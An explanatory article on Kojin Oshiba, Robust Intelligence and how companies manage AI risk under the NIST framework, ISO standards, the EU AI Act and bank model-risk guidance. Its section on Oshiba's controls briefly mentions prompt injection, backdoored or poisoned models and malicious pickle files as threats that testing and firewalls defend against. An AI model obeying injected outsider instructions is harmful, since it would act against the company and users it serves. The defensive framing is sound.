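# Kojin Oshiba on enterprise AI risk management, the NIST framework and standards

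## Oshiba, Robust Intelligence and the main AI risk frameworks

Kojin Oshiba is a computer scientist who co-founded Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company that sold software for testing and protecting AI models. In interviews, Oshiba has argued that companies should look for AI risk (the chance that an AI system causes harm, combined with how serious the harm would be) before any damage occurs, and keep looking while a model is in use. A voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two international standards, and the European Union's AI Act also address these practices.

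### Career and company

Oshiba grew up mainly in Tokyo and entered Harvard in 2014. According to an interview in the Japanese trade paper Weekly BCN, he began with social philosophy and changed fields after deciding that changing society takes data more than theory. He then joined a graduate seminar taught by the computer scientist Yaron Singer, and the two started publishing together. One of their papers, *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018), examined whether small changes in what loan applicants report could make a machine learning model misclassify them. The team had no access to the model used by the online lender LendingClub, so it trained a neural network as a stand-in, using data from 421,095 applications. The network predicted an applicant's loan grade, from A (the cheapest loans) to G, and got 94.46% of test cases right. Changing the applicants'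 numbers by an average of 1.3% per feature made the network misgrade 95% of the profiles. The strongest attacks required knowledge of the network's internals, but changing only the loan-to-income ratio, which an applicant could do by rounding, also worked fairly well. Training the network against the attacks raised its worst-case accuracy from 50% to 70%.

Oshiba had planned on a research career but founded Robust Intelligence with Singer in 2019, the year he graduated. He described its main inventions to Help Net Security's *AI security 2024*: algorithmic red teaming, in which software takes the place of human testers and searches a model for weaknesses, and an AI firewall, which checks a running application's inputs and outputs and blocks unsafe ones. The first sale went to the travel company Expedia in September 2020, when the product was still a mock-up in a design program, as the writer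 Lacy Warner, in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, tells it. Expedia's head of data science wanted the software for quality assurance perhaps more than for security, which fits Oshiba's recollection that early customers worried most about their own engineers' mistakes. JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte, Intuit and the US government followed. In early 2023 customers stopped spending on older kinds of AI, and Oshiba led a team of two engineers with six weeks to build a prototype firewall for large language models. (Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor, published Warner's profile, so it is a friendly account.)

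Cisco, the networking company, already owned a stake in Robust Intelligence when it announced in August 2024 that it would buy the firm. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported that the price was undisclosed; Warner puts Cisco's bid at $400 million. An update to Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that the purchase was complete. Other dates circulate, such as June 2024 in 三澤's Cisco slides, *Security for AI / AI Agent Defense Claw* (2026), but the company's own notice from the time is more reliable. The slides also link the purchase to a product called Cisco AI Defense.

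Oshiba's role in late 2026 is unconfirmed. Two undated biographies, Silicon Valley Japan Platform's *SVJP Welcomes Kojin Oshiba as new Executive Committee Member* and Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba*, say that he "now leads" Cisco's "AI organization". That wording is probably loose, since The Org's staff directory entry, *Kojin Oshiba*, gives his title as Director of Engineering, AI, which would not normally mean running all of a large company's AI work. The latest dated evidence is a January 2026 paper on a language model for cybersecurity, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which lists Oshiba as an author at Foundation AI, a research team that Cisco gained through the acquisition.

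### Enterprise risk and model risk

Enterprise risk management is a company's single process for identifying, ranking, owning and treating all its risks, from credit to cyberattack. The company usually keeps a register that lists each risk with its estimated likelihood and cost and the person responsible for it. That person proposes a treatment: stop the activity, reduce the likelihood or the damage, pass the loss to someone else (usually an insurer), or accept it. Because all the risks are in one register, managers can compare spending on fraud prevention with spending on backup servers.

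Suppose a lender estimates a 5% chance each year of a failure that would cost $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a control that halves the chance is worth up to $50,000 a year. The lender can base that estimate on decades of claims if the risk is burglary or flooding, but a new AI system may have no claims history, so the estimate has to come from testing or somebody's judgement.

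Model risk is a narrower category, covering loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The model can be a plain statistical formula or a neural network. Banks have managed model risk formally for years. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance on it. Under the guidance, a bank keeps an inventory of its models, has people who did not build a model check it, and compares the model's outputs with what later happens. One of the checks is sensitivity analysis, which tests whether a slight change in an input moves the output by a reasonable amount.

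The Harvard loan experiment is a form of sensitivity analysis in which an algorithm chose the most damaging small changes, instead of an analyst trying a few. It shows why the check matters, because a validator who looked only at the 94% accuracy figure would have passed the model.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

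NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. That is close to what a corporate risk manager would write, but NIST counts harm to people, to society and to the environment as well as harm to the organisation. The framework sorts the work into four functions, which NIST divides further into 72 outcomes. For a lender with an automated loan-grading model, one task under each might look like this:

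- **Govern**: name the executive who answers for the model and decide who has the authority to switch it off. Govern runs through the other three functions, since somebody has to own whatever they turn up.
- **Map**: write down what the model is for, whom it affects and where its data come from. Here the lender would record that applicants type in their own income and that nobody checks it.
- **Measure**: test the model against what Map recorded. The lender could change reported income by 1% across a sample of applications and count how many grades flip.
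- **Manage**: rank the results against other problems and act on them, for instance by demanding payslips when an applicant sits near the border between two grades, or by withdrawing the model.

The NIST framework has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificate. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, so two lenders could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

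### The ISO standards

Two standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC. Both are voluntary and are meant for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, but they serve different purposes.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work: a written policy, assigned responsibilities, regular risk assessments, internal audits, and reviews by top management. An outside auditor can check these and issue a certificate, which covers the organisation's processes but not its AI products. A certified lender could therefore still run a loan model that a 1.3% change defeats, although its procedures should lead someone to look for the weakness and decide what to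 do about it.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance on AI risk management. It sets no requirements, so companies cannot be certified against it. It follows the structure of ISO 31000, the general standard that many companies already use for enterprise risk management, and adds AI-specific guidance at each step, such as on risks that come from training data or from a system that changes after release. It is the most direct way for a company to add AI to a risk register already based on ISO 31000.

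ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a company are normally its own. A wrongly refused loan may cost the lender almost nothing but prevent the applicant from buying a house. A company that ranks risks only by their cost to the business would put that failure near the bottom of its register. ISO/IEC 42001 guards against this by requiring a separate assessment of a system's impact on individuals and society, and NIST does so through its wider list of harms. Treating AI "like other business risks" can therefore mean two different things, depending on whose losses the company counts.

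### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a law, and fines for the most serious breaches can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people in the EU use what the systems produce. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is nearly the same as NIST's definition. But the legislators did much of the ranking themselves, so a company cannot decide that a use is low-risk if the Act lists it as high-risk.

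The Act prohibits practices in the top risk category, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell and use them only under detailed conditions. These include software that screens job applicants and software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, so a loan-grading model for consumers would normally count as high-risk. Some other systems have disclosure requirements. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining uses, such as spam filters, have few or no specific requirements. General-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on, have separate rules.

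A company's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider, and it must run a risk management process, document the system and show that it conforms to the Act before selling it. The bank is the deployer, and it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. A bank that builds its own system and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

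Oshiba told Help Net Security that generative applications run almost exclusively on third-party models. A company that builds its own application on such a model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that application, though it might easily assume it is only a deployer. The model's maker has the duties that apply to the model itself.

### Oshiba's words and the company's

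Little of what Robust Intelligence published about these frameworks is in Oshiba's own voice. The main statements that are:

- 6 January 2023, the interview in Weekly BCN, in Japanese and partly in the reporter's paraphrase. Oshiba recalls foreseeing a time when companies would have to face the risks of AI, and explains the move to managing risk over a model's whole life.
- 8 August 2024, when Help Net Security ran its interview. This is the fullest statement, with five answers on testing, regulation and the future of AI security. Oshiba lists NIST among several bodies that have issued guidance, and mentions the EU AI Act as one of the few AI bills to become law. He names neither the AI RMF nor any ISO standard.
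- Undated, Robust Intelligence's *PYMNTS AI Effect Interview*, with a short quotation about phishing and data theft taking new forms as companies build AI applications for internal use.
- Undated, but after the sale to Cisco, the remarks in Warner's profile, mostly about how the company began.
- 14 January 2026, a panel that GLOBIS's *AI共創時代の生存戦略* (2026) lists, with Oshiba as one of four speakers. Its subject was how Japan can stay independent between the United States and China, which is some way from corporate risk management.

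Oshiba's research papers add technical evidence but no argument about governance. A publication index, *Kojin Oshiba*, lists five from 2018 to 2025, on subjects such as attacks on image recognition and the use of language models for security.

The company said more. In 2023, Robust Intelligence's *The AI Security blog* carried posts on what the White House's agreement with leading AI companies meant for enterprises (24 July) and on automated testing under the US executive order on AI (30 October). On an unsigned product page, the company promised that customers could meet standards "including NIST" through a single integration, but it did not specify which NIST document. If it meant the AI RMF, the promise was too broad, because software can do much of the testing under Measure but cannot appoint an executive to be accountable for a loan model. Nothing in the interviews shows Oshiba making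 this claim.

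## The case for managing AI like other business risks

Oshiba, Singer and their company made this argument in pieces, over several interviews and posts. Put together, it runs:

1. AI models fail in ways that their owners do not expect.
2. Many of the failures are silent. The model takes bad input and returns a wrong answer, with no error message.
3. The causes lie inside the company as well as with attackers.
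4. So the company needs one process for managing these risks, covering a model's whole life.

Oshiba made the first, third and fourth points in interviews. The second point and the phrase "business risk" come from Singer and from company posts. The phrase appears in Robust Intelligence's unsigned *A Guide to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

### The evidence for each step

Oshiba told Help Net Security that AI systems are extremely sensitive to small changes in data, and cited his own research as proof. Singer made the same point on a podcast by the data company Databricks, saying such changes usually occur because new data differs from the training data, someone collects or enters it incorrectly, or an adversary plants it. The Harvard loan experiment supports only part of this, because an algorithm picked the most damaging changes, and a random error of the same size would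 usually do less damage. *Planning for Mistakes*, a CMU textbook chapter, reaches a similar practical conclusion without assuming an attacker. It recommends that designers expect a model to sometimes be wrong for unknown reasons, and build the surrounding system so that its mistakes do no damage.

AI can fail silently. Singer's example, which the podcast host Harris recounts in *Catching edge cases in AI*, is a user who types a birth year into a field meant for age. Software that checks only for a number will accept 1985. An undated company post, Robust Intelligence's *Operational Risks of AI*, describes a team that learns of such an error a month later, when unusually many customers have left. (The post lists Oshiba as the contact but names no author, so the words may not be his.) People with no product to sell also describe failures that are hard to notice. MLSysBook's textbook chapter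 *Robust AI* contrasts a crashing server with a forecasting model that starts making bad predictions, and the IEEE Computer Society counts data faults among the most frequent failures and the hardest to detect. Ordinary software can also be silently wrong, as when a spreadsheet contains a faulty formula, but a lender often cannot check a model's answer until the borrower repays or defaults, which may take years.

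Oshiba told Weekly BCN in January 2023 that the company's founders had expected to sell protection against outside threats. Their early customers also wanted internal monitoring, because executives worried more about negligence by their own engineers and data scientists than about outsiders. The company then expanded from security to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development, and built a platform for most common kinds of model, whether they processed images or text.

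This is a founder's recollection of what customers feared, not a count of what went wrong. Still, only one of the seven sample failures in the Robust Intelligence post involves an attacker. Singer also described to Databricks how an internal failure can happen without obvious carelessness. A data scientist builds a model on the assumption that its text input never contains capital letters, doesn't document the assumption, and passes the model to another team. The model then breaks when the new team gives it text with capitals.

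According to the Robust Intelligence post, if two data scientists test models differently, nobody can tell which models are ready for use. Singer added that heads of data science often lack even an inventory of their models. Oshiba told Help Net Security that further training on harmless data can create new vulnerabilities, so testing once before launch is not enough.

These are good reasons for a common standard and repeated checks, but they do not yet show that AI belongs in the same risk register as fraud and fire. That conclusion also depends on AI risks competing with the others for the same money and managers' attention, a premise that none of the sources states. The conclusion also favoured the company's product, automated testing throughout a model's life, although other companies could follow the advice with their own tools.

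### Operational, ethical and security risks

Singer divided AI risk into operational, ethical and security risks in a keynote at a summit where Oshiba gave the closing remarks. Robust Intelligence's *Reflecting on the AI Risk Management Summit 2023 in Tokyo* summarises the keynote but does not define the categories. The company's list of failures suggests that a broken data feed is an operational risk, a model that discriminates is an ethical risk, and an outsider feeding a model malicious inputs is a security risk.

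Some cases fit two categories. Suppose a data supplier changes its file format, and records for applicants from one district start arriving incomplete. The loan model then rejects more of these applicants, most of whom belong to one ethnic group. This is both an operational failure and an ethical one, because "operational" and "security" describe how a failure starts, while "ethical" describes the harm it does. The company's Robust Intelligence guide says that poor data can cause discrimination. If the data team records only a broken feed, it will repair the feed and close the case, and nobody will ask whether the lender should reconsider the people it rejected. The register should have one entry with both labels and one person responsible for the whole case.

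Oshiba divided AI risks differently in a talk to the Silicon Valley Japan Platform (SVJP), apparently in September 2023. SVJP's page on the talk, *Constraining AI Risks*, lists faults in the model itself, such as confident false statements, and harmful uses of AI, such as faked images. The second group covers much more than failures of a company's own models, because a stranger's faked image may hurt a company that owns no AI.

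### The comparison with early cybersecurity

In August 2024, Oshiba told Help Net Security that AI security "closely resembles the early years of cybersecurity". He said that AI development was outpacing security, attacks were becoming more frequent and sophisticated, and most companies' existing methods left a gap.

Seven months earlier, in PYMNTS's *AI’s Commercialization Puts Enterprise Security Under the Microscope*, Oshiba had stressed a difference between AI and cybersecurity. He said a company's head of security knows the parts of cybersecurity, such as databases, networks and email, and can find a solution for each, but that with AI, the parts and their remedies were not widely known.

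The two statements are mostly consistent, because one compares AI security with early cybersecurity and the other compares it with cybersecurity today. Oshiba's undated remark to Robust Intelligence's audience that "very classic" threats were reappearing in new forms is consistent with both. If the comparison holds, AI security should eventually develop its own list of known parts and standard remedies.

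But one of the differences Oshiba named will probably remain as the field matures. He told PYMNTS that generative models can produce "infinite patterns", often in real time, and called this a huge difference for risk management. A mature field may know which tests to run on such a model and still be unable to test every output. The history of cybersecurity is therefore a better guide to how companies might organise AI risk management than to how much risk will remain afterwards.

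### A loan model in the risk register

In an invented example, a lender grants 1,000 loans a month through its website. The web form should send the lender's grading model the number of years an applicant has spent in their current job. After a software update, the form sends the starting year instead, so a person who started in 2015 appears to have 2,015 years of service. The model treats long service as a sign of reliability, so it grades 50 loans a month too highly.

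Each of these loans costs the lender $2,000 in lost interest and extra defaults, or $100,000 a month in total. Nobody notices for three months, and correcting the records costs another $100,000. The lender guesses that a fault like this has a 10% chance of happening each year.

| Register field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Corrupted employment field leads to wrong loan grades |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
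| Probability | 10% a year |
| Loss if it happens | $400,000 |
| Expected loss | 10% × $400,000 = $40,000 a year |
| Treatment | Reject impossible values; compare each month's grades with the last |

The entry is useful because it gives the problem an owner and estimates the cost of leaving the fault undetected. If a monthly comparison exposes the fault after one month instead of three, the loss falls to $200,000 and the expected loss to $20,000 a year, so the comparison is worth up to $20,000 a year. Rejecting any value above 60 years would cost almost nothing and would catch this particular fault on the first day.

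The weakest figure is the 10%. If the true probability is 2%, the expected loss is $8,000 a year, and if it is 30%, the expected loss is $120,000. That range could move the entry from the bottom of the register to the top. Past incidents are a poor guide because the lender's records include only the faults that somebody noticed, so a model looks safer when its faults are harder to notice. The lender could plant errors and time how long staff take to find them. That would improve the estimate of the loss, but it would not reveal how often real faults occur.

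Multiplying probability by loss also hides whether failures are connected. Suppose the employment field also feeds a fraud model and a credit-limit model, each with its own $40,000 entry. The three entries add up to $120,000 a year whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the lender should lose the full $1.2 million in the same year about once in a thousand years. If one bad field causes all three, that should happen about once in ten years. A lender that can survive a $400,000 loss but not a $1.2 million one needs to know which is true. Failures can also be connected across a whole industry, where no single register would show it. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

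Attackers cause a different problem because the probability changes as they learn. If applicants discover that a false starting date earns a better grade, the number of bad loans will rise above 50 a month. When the lender blocks that trick, some of them will look for another field to falsify. Burglars adapt too, but attackers can reuse a successful trick much faster than burglars can repeat a break-in.

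If the fault ran the other way and the model refused 50 sound applicants a month, the expected loss in the register would drop close to zero, because the applicants would bear almost all the harm. This is the most serious objection to treating AI as a business risk. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governance bodies. Lawsuits do make companies bear some of the loss. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and many refused applicants will never learn that a data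 fault was the reason. A register can account for this harm only if it records harm to people separately and sets a limit on it that savings elsewhere cannot offset.

### Bank model risk guidance

Banks have the closest precedent for this approach, though Oshiba does not make the comparison in any of these interviews. The nearest he came was telling PYMNTS that banks traditionally check their software suppliers for IT risk, and that AI vendors, whose models may come from unknown sources, are harder to check.

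On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 US guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists what the agencies rescinded. The old guidance had no size threshold, according to a comparison of the two texts by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). As late as October 2025 the bank trade group CBA (2025) called it an effective foundation even for banks adopting AI, while asking for clarification.

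The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has much in common with the argument above. It keeps the independent checks and monitoring of the 2011 version. The agencies want reviewers involved throughout a model's life, with enough standing to force changes. They advise banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, which is the problem with the employment field. They also warn that serious risk can remain after rigorous validation. They accept that a bank may never see a vendor's underlying code or data, but still expect it to understand the product and track its results.

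The guidance is narrower than Oshiba's case in other ways. It defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so the refused applicants count only if they cost the bank money. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), telling banks to rely on their own risk practices for these. It therefore covers a neural network that grades loans but not a chatbot built on a language model. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes the omission to the pace of the technology, not to a belief that such systems need no governance.

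The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. (US agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call AI.) The framework instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. Banks should manage the risk AI adds to their existing operational, compliance and credit risks, and they need no separate AI risk appetite, meaning a stated amount of risk they are willing to take. This is the strongest official support for the view that AI risk is business risk, but it is evidence of what one regulator considers sensible, not of better results. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

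Banks had been validating and monitoring traditional statistical models for years, so the Robust Intelligence guide seems to have overstated the difference when it argued that AI requires ways of managing risk that those models never did. AI calls for new tests, but much of the management process around them already existed.

### Frontier AI and ordinary company uses

The most direct challenge to this approach is *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which covers general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The paper argues that most AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, were designed for narrower systems, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus on frontier ones. Risk management normally begins by defining a system's intended use and boundaries, which is simple for a loan model but much harder for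 a system that can write code, give medical advice and imitate a customer.

Ziosi and colleagues also put safety ahead of business objectives. They use the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They leave out two treatments that any corporate risk manager would use (passing a risk to someone else and accepting it) because neither reduces the harm. If a lender insures itself against wrongly refusing applicants, it can record the risk as treated in its register, but those applicants are no better off. Ziosi and colleagues still draw on established risk management, arranging their open problems by the stages of ISO 31000, which many companies use for their risk registers.

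The best argument for managing AI like other business risks is that an ordinary company can narrow a system's use even when its developer cannot. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to answer questions about mortgages can restrict the topics, deny it access to customer accounts, send doubtful cases to staff, and switch it off. These controls limit the worst outcome even if nobody knows everything the model could do elsewhere. The bank also doesn't need a precise probability of harm to decide how much control to apply. The OCC suggests ranking uses by their potential consequences, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. By those criteria, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

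The reply gets weaker as companies give AI more authority. In 2024, Oshiba told Help Net Security that he expected companies to connect AI to more of their systems, and that this would attract more attackers. An agent that reads email, changes customer records and moves money can cause losses in far more ways than a mortgage chatbot can, and its owner may not be able to list them all. The bank would have to cap what the agent can spend and change before it could credibly estimate the potential loss.

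## Using the NIST framework, ISO standards and the EU AI Act

Oshiba gave his most practical advice, a sequence of four controls, to Help Net Security in August 2024. He didn't tie any of them to a particular standard, but a company using the NIST framework would recognise them. They cover much of the framework's technical work but little else in it.

### Oshiba's controls and Singer's steps

Suppose a lender downloads a free language model to build a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions. Under the advice Oshiba gave Help Net Security, it would do the following:

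1. Scan the model's files. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Some models come as pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when someone opens it, so a malicious file could attack the lender's computer before the model had answered a single question.
2. Test the model before adopting it. Static tests examine the files and data for backdoors or poisoned training examples. Dynamic tests run the model and record how it responds, with algorithmic red teaming supplying the attacks. One such attack is prompt injection, in which an outsider's text gets the model to follow that person's instructions instead of the company's. Oshiba said the results may determine whether a company builds on the model.
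3. Keep testing. If the lender fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own letters to customers, it should test again, even though the letters are harmless.
4. Check inputs and outputs once borrowers are using the chatbot. Oshiba compared the AI firewall to the firewalls that filter traffic to websites. He wanted one that works with any model, which would let the lender change models and keep the filter.

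This list mainly covers security for generative AI. It is narrower than the case Oshiba had made to Weekly BCN the year before, when he stressed customers' worries about their own engineers. For example, if the web form sends the grading model a starting year instead of years of service, file scans and model tests would find nothing, because the model itself works as before. Only a check on inputs could catch the fault, and Oshiba described that check as a way to detect safety and security threats. The company's platform also tested data, but a lender working only from the 2024 list might not think to test its own.

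Singer had presented a broader set of steps in a 2023 keynote in Tokyo, which Robust Intelligence's summary lists as policy, testing, protection and reporting. Policy means identifying vulnerabilities, deciding how to control them, and recording those decisions. Testing and protection correspond to Oshiba's later controls, while reporting means automatically sending the test results to the relevant departments. The summary gives no details of Oshiba's closing remarks, so the four steps can be attributed only to Singer.

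NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes that the framework expects under each function. Compared with that list, the two sets of advice line up roughly like this:

| NIST function | Oshiba's controls | Singer's steps | What they leave thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | None | Policy; part of reporting | Executive responsibility, staff training, retiring old systems |
| Map | Scanning third-party files, in part | Identifying vulnerabilities, under policy | Purpose, context, affected people, whether to use AI at all |
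| Measure | Testing before adoption; retesting | Testing | Appeals and feedback; risks that nobody can measure |
| Manage | Deciding whether to build on a model; checking inputs and outputs | Protection; part of reporting | Ranking risks, recovering from incidents, telling the people harmed |

The biggest gap is under Map. NIST asks a company to record what a system is for, where people will use it, and the likelihood and size of its effects on individuals and society. That information should let the company make an initial go/no-go decision about designing or deploying the system. Oshiba's stopping point comes after testing, when the company decides whether a particular model is safe enough to build on. The lender might find a model that passes every test and still serve borrowers better by hiring more telephone staff. NIST allows for that by asking companies to consider alternatives that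 don't use AI.

Both lists barely mention people outside the company. Under Measure, NIST asks organizations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. If a data fault makes the lender refuse creditworthy applicants, an appeal may be the first sign of it.

Testing software is most useful for the outcomes under Measure, which make up 22 of the framework's 72. Some of those 22 also need people, such as the one that calls for consulting outside experts and affected communities. Because the outcomes are not equally important, 22 out of 72 doesn't measure how much of the framework the software covers, but a company with excellent testing software would still have most of the outcomes left to achieve.

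### The company's guide and checklists

Robust Intelligence published its unsigned guide to the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, the day the framework came out. The company described the framework as help with "the business risk that comes with AI adoption", a narrower scope than NIST's own. It also quoted NIST on risks to individuals and society, and acknowledged that a failing model can harm consumers. But in its main example of discrimination, a loan model biased by race, it objected that the model would break regulations and conflict with the lender's financial inclusion goals, without mentioning the applicants' own losses.

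In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide to managing technology risks within a company's risk portfolio. The announcement lists "super intelligence", the term the OCC's framework uses for AI, among the fields the guide covers, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. The draft encourages organisations to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks. This supports Oshiba's case for managing AI within the wider business, but a company would still need something like the AI RMF to account for harm that doesn't affect its finances or reputation.

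The guide also calls continuous validation the "best way to adhere" to the framework. This is the company's term for automated testing of models and data throughout development and use. The advice to test is sound, because NIST wants companies to test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. In June 2026 NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI security. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

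The claim that continuous validation is the "best way to adhere" is harder to defend, because the company did not compare it with any other approach and testing is only part of the framework. NIST expects most users to set up governance first, then start with Map before going on to Measure or Manage. The order matters because a test needs a threshold. Software can count how many creditworthy applicants a loan model refuses, but somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals are too many.

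In May 2023, Robust Intelligence's *New Capabilities to Stay Ahead of AI Risk* advertised "policy checklists" that set out the steps for aligning with frameworks such as the AI RMF. NIST had said that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order.

The company reasonably complained that many frameworks use vague language. One NIST outcome reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A checklist would at least remind the lender to write its tolerance down, but ticking boxes could replace judgement. For example, NIST also asks companies to document the likelihood of each impact, and the lender could tick that box with its untested guess of 10% a year.

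The May 2023 release also had features beyond testing, including a dashboard that showed the state of all of a customer's models in use and a tool that wrote documentation automatically. Both would help with Govern, which calls for an inventory of AI systems and clear records. The customer would still have to decide who answers for a model and whether to retire it.

### The seller's interest

Robust Intelligence was selling what it recommended. The guide ends by inviting readers to request a demo, and Oshiba told Help Net Security that algorithmic red teaming and the AI firewall were the company's own innovations before recommending both. The gaps are also consistent with this commercial interest, because a company doesn't need a testing platform to ask refused applicants what went wrong or to decide against building a chatbot.

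The interviewer asked about testing and validation, so Oshiba may not have left these things out on purpose.

In the company's defense, a voluntary framework changes little if nobody can apply it. NIST made a similar point in its slides, *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which describe earlier sets of principles as "too high-level for implementers". NIST therefore supplies tools of its own, including a Playbook of suggested actions for each outcome. The case for buying software is strong for testing a language model with repeated attacks, because few companies could write and run hundreds of tests by hand after every change. For Govern and Map, the Playbook and some well-run meetings may be enough. To allow for the seller's interest, a buyer can first go through NIST's outcomes and mark those that need a human decision, then look for software to help with the rest.

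### Oshiba's view of regulation

Oshiba told Help Net Security that AI rules were changing so quickly that companies could struggle to keep up. He said initiatives around the world shared many principles but reflected the concerns of each region. Where cohesive regulation was missing, he saw standards as "a guidepost" for companies that wanted to act early. He also said the few AI laws in force did "not yet comprehensively protect" against existing and emerging risks.

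He was talking about laws written specifically for AI. Older laws cover some of the same harms. For example, a US lender that refuses applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Robust Intelligence had noted in May 2023 that US agencies were examining whether existing regulations covered AI.

Oshiba had a higher opinion of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he called "among the more impactful attempts to date" to protect people and society. He praised its safety and security requirements as specific, but described the order as limited to the federal government. Most of the order did instruct federal agencies, but it also covered some private companies. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government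 their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests.

The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, until the government set a different threshold. A lender fine-tuning a free model would have used far less computing than that. Oshiba's description was therefore close to right for an ordinary company using AI, but wrong for the developers of the largest models.

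### The rules in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duties. Oshiba had thought it "very possible" that Congress would soon vote on AI safety bills. Asahi Kasei's *ARC Watching* (2026), a Japanese corporate newsletter, reported in January 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. In November 2025, Trump had asked Congress for a uniform national standard because he feared that state rules would hold back the technology, but he did not specify what the standard should contain. State rules were still about to take effect in November 2026, which suggests that Congress had not replaced them.

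Oshiba gave two examples of states with AI laws, Colorado and New York. In New York's case, he may have meant the bias audit rule that his company's software supported, which is a New York City law. Colorado's 2024 law would have made the NIST framework, which Oshiba called a "guidepost", part of a legal defense. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher, a company facing enforcement could have defended itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, red teaming or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable framework.

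The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the risk management and impact assessment duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or ISO. From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people when it uses an automated system to help make an important decision about them, such as whether to grant a loan. If the decision goes against them, they can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the case, as far as is commercially reasonable.

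Applicants who use these rights could find faults that a company's own tests miss. An applicant refused because of a corrupted employment field could request the data, see the error and have it corrected, although the law does not require lenders to correct the model's scores. This also moves some of the work of finding errors from the company to the applicant, who has to suspect a mistake and request the data.

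That autumn, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups had asked Colorado's attorney general to revisit the proposed rules for applying the law, partly because companies had little time to prepare.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law also covers systems that assist a person. If a loan officer understands the model's grade, weighs it against other information and has the authority to overrule it, the lender may fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's.

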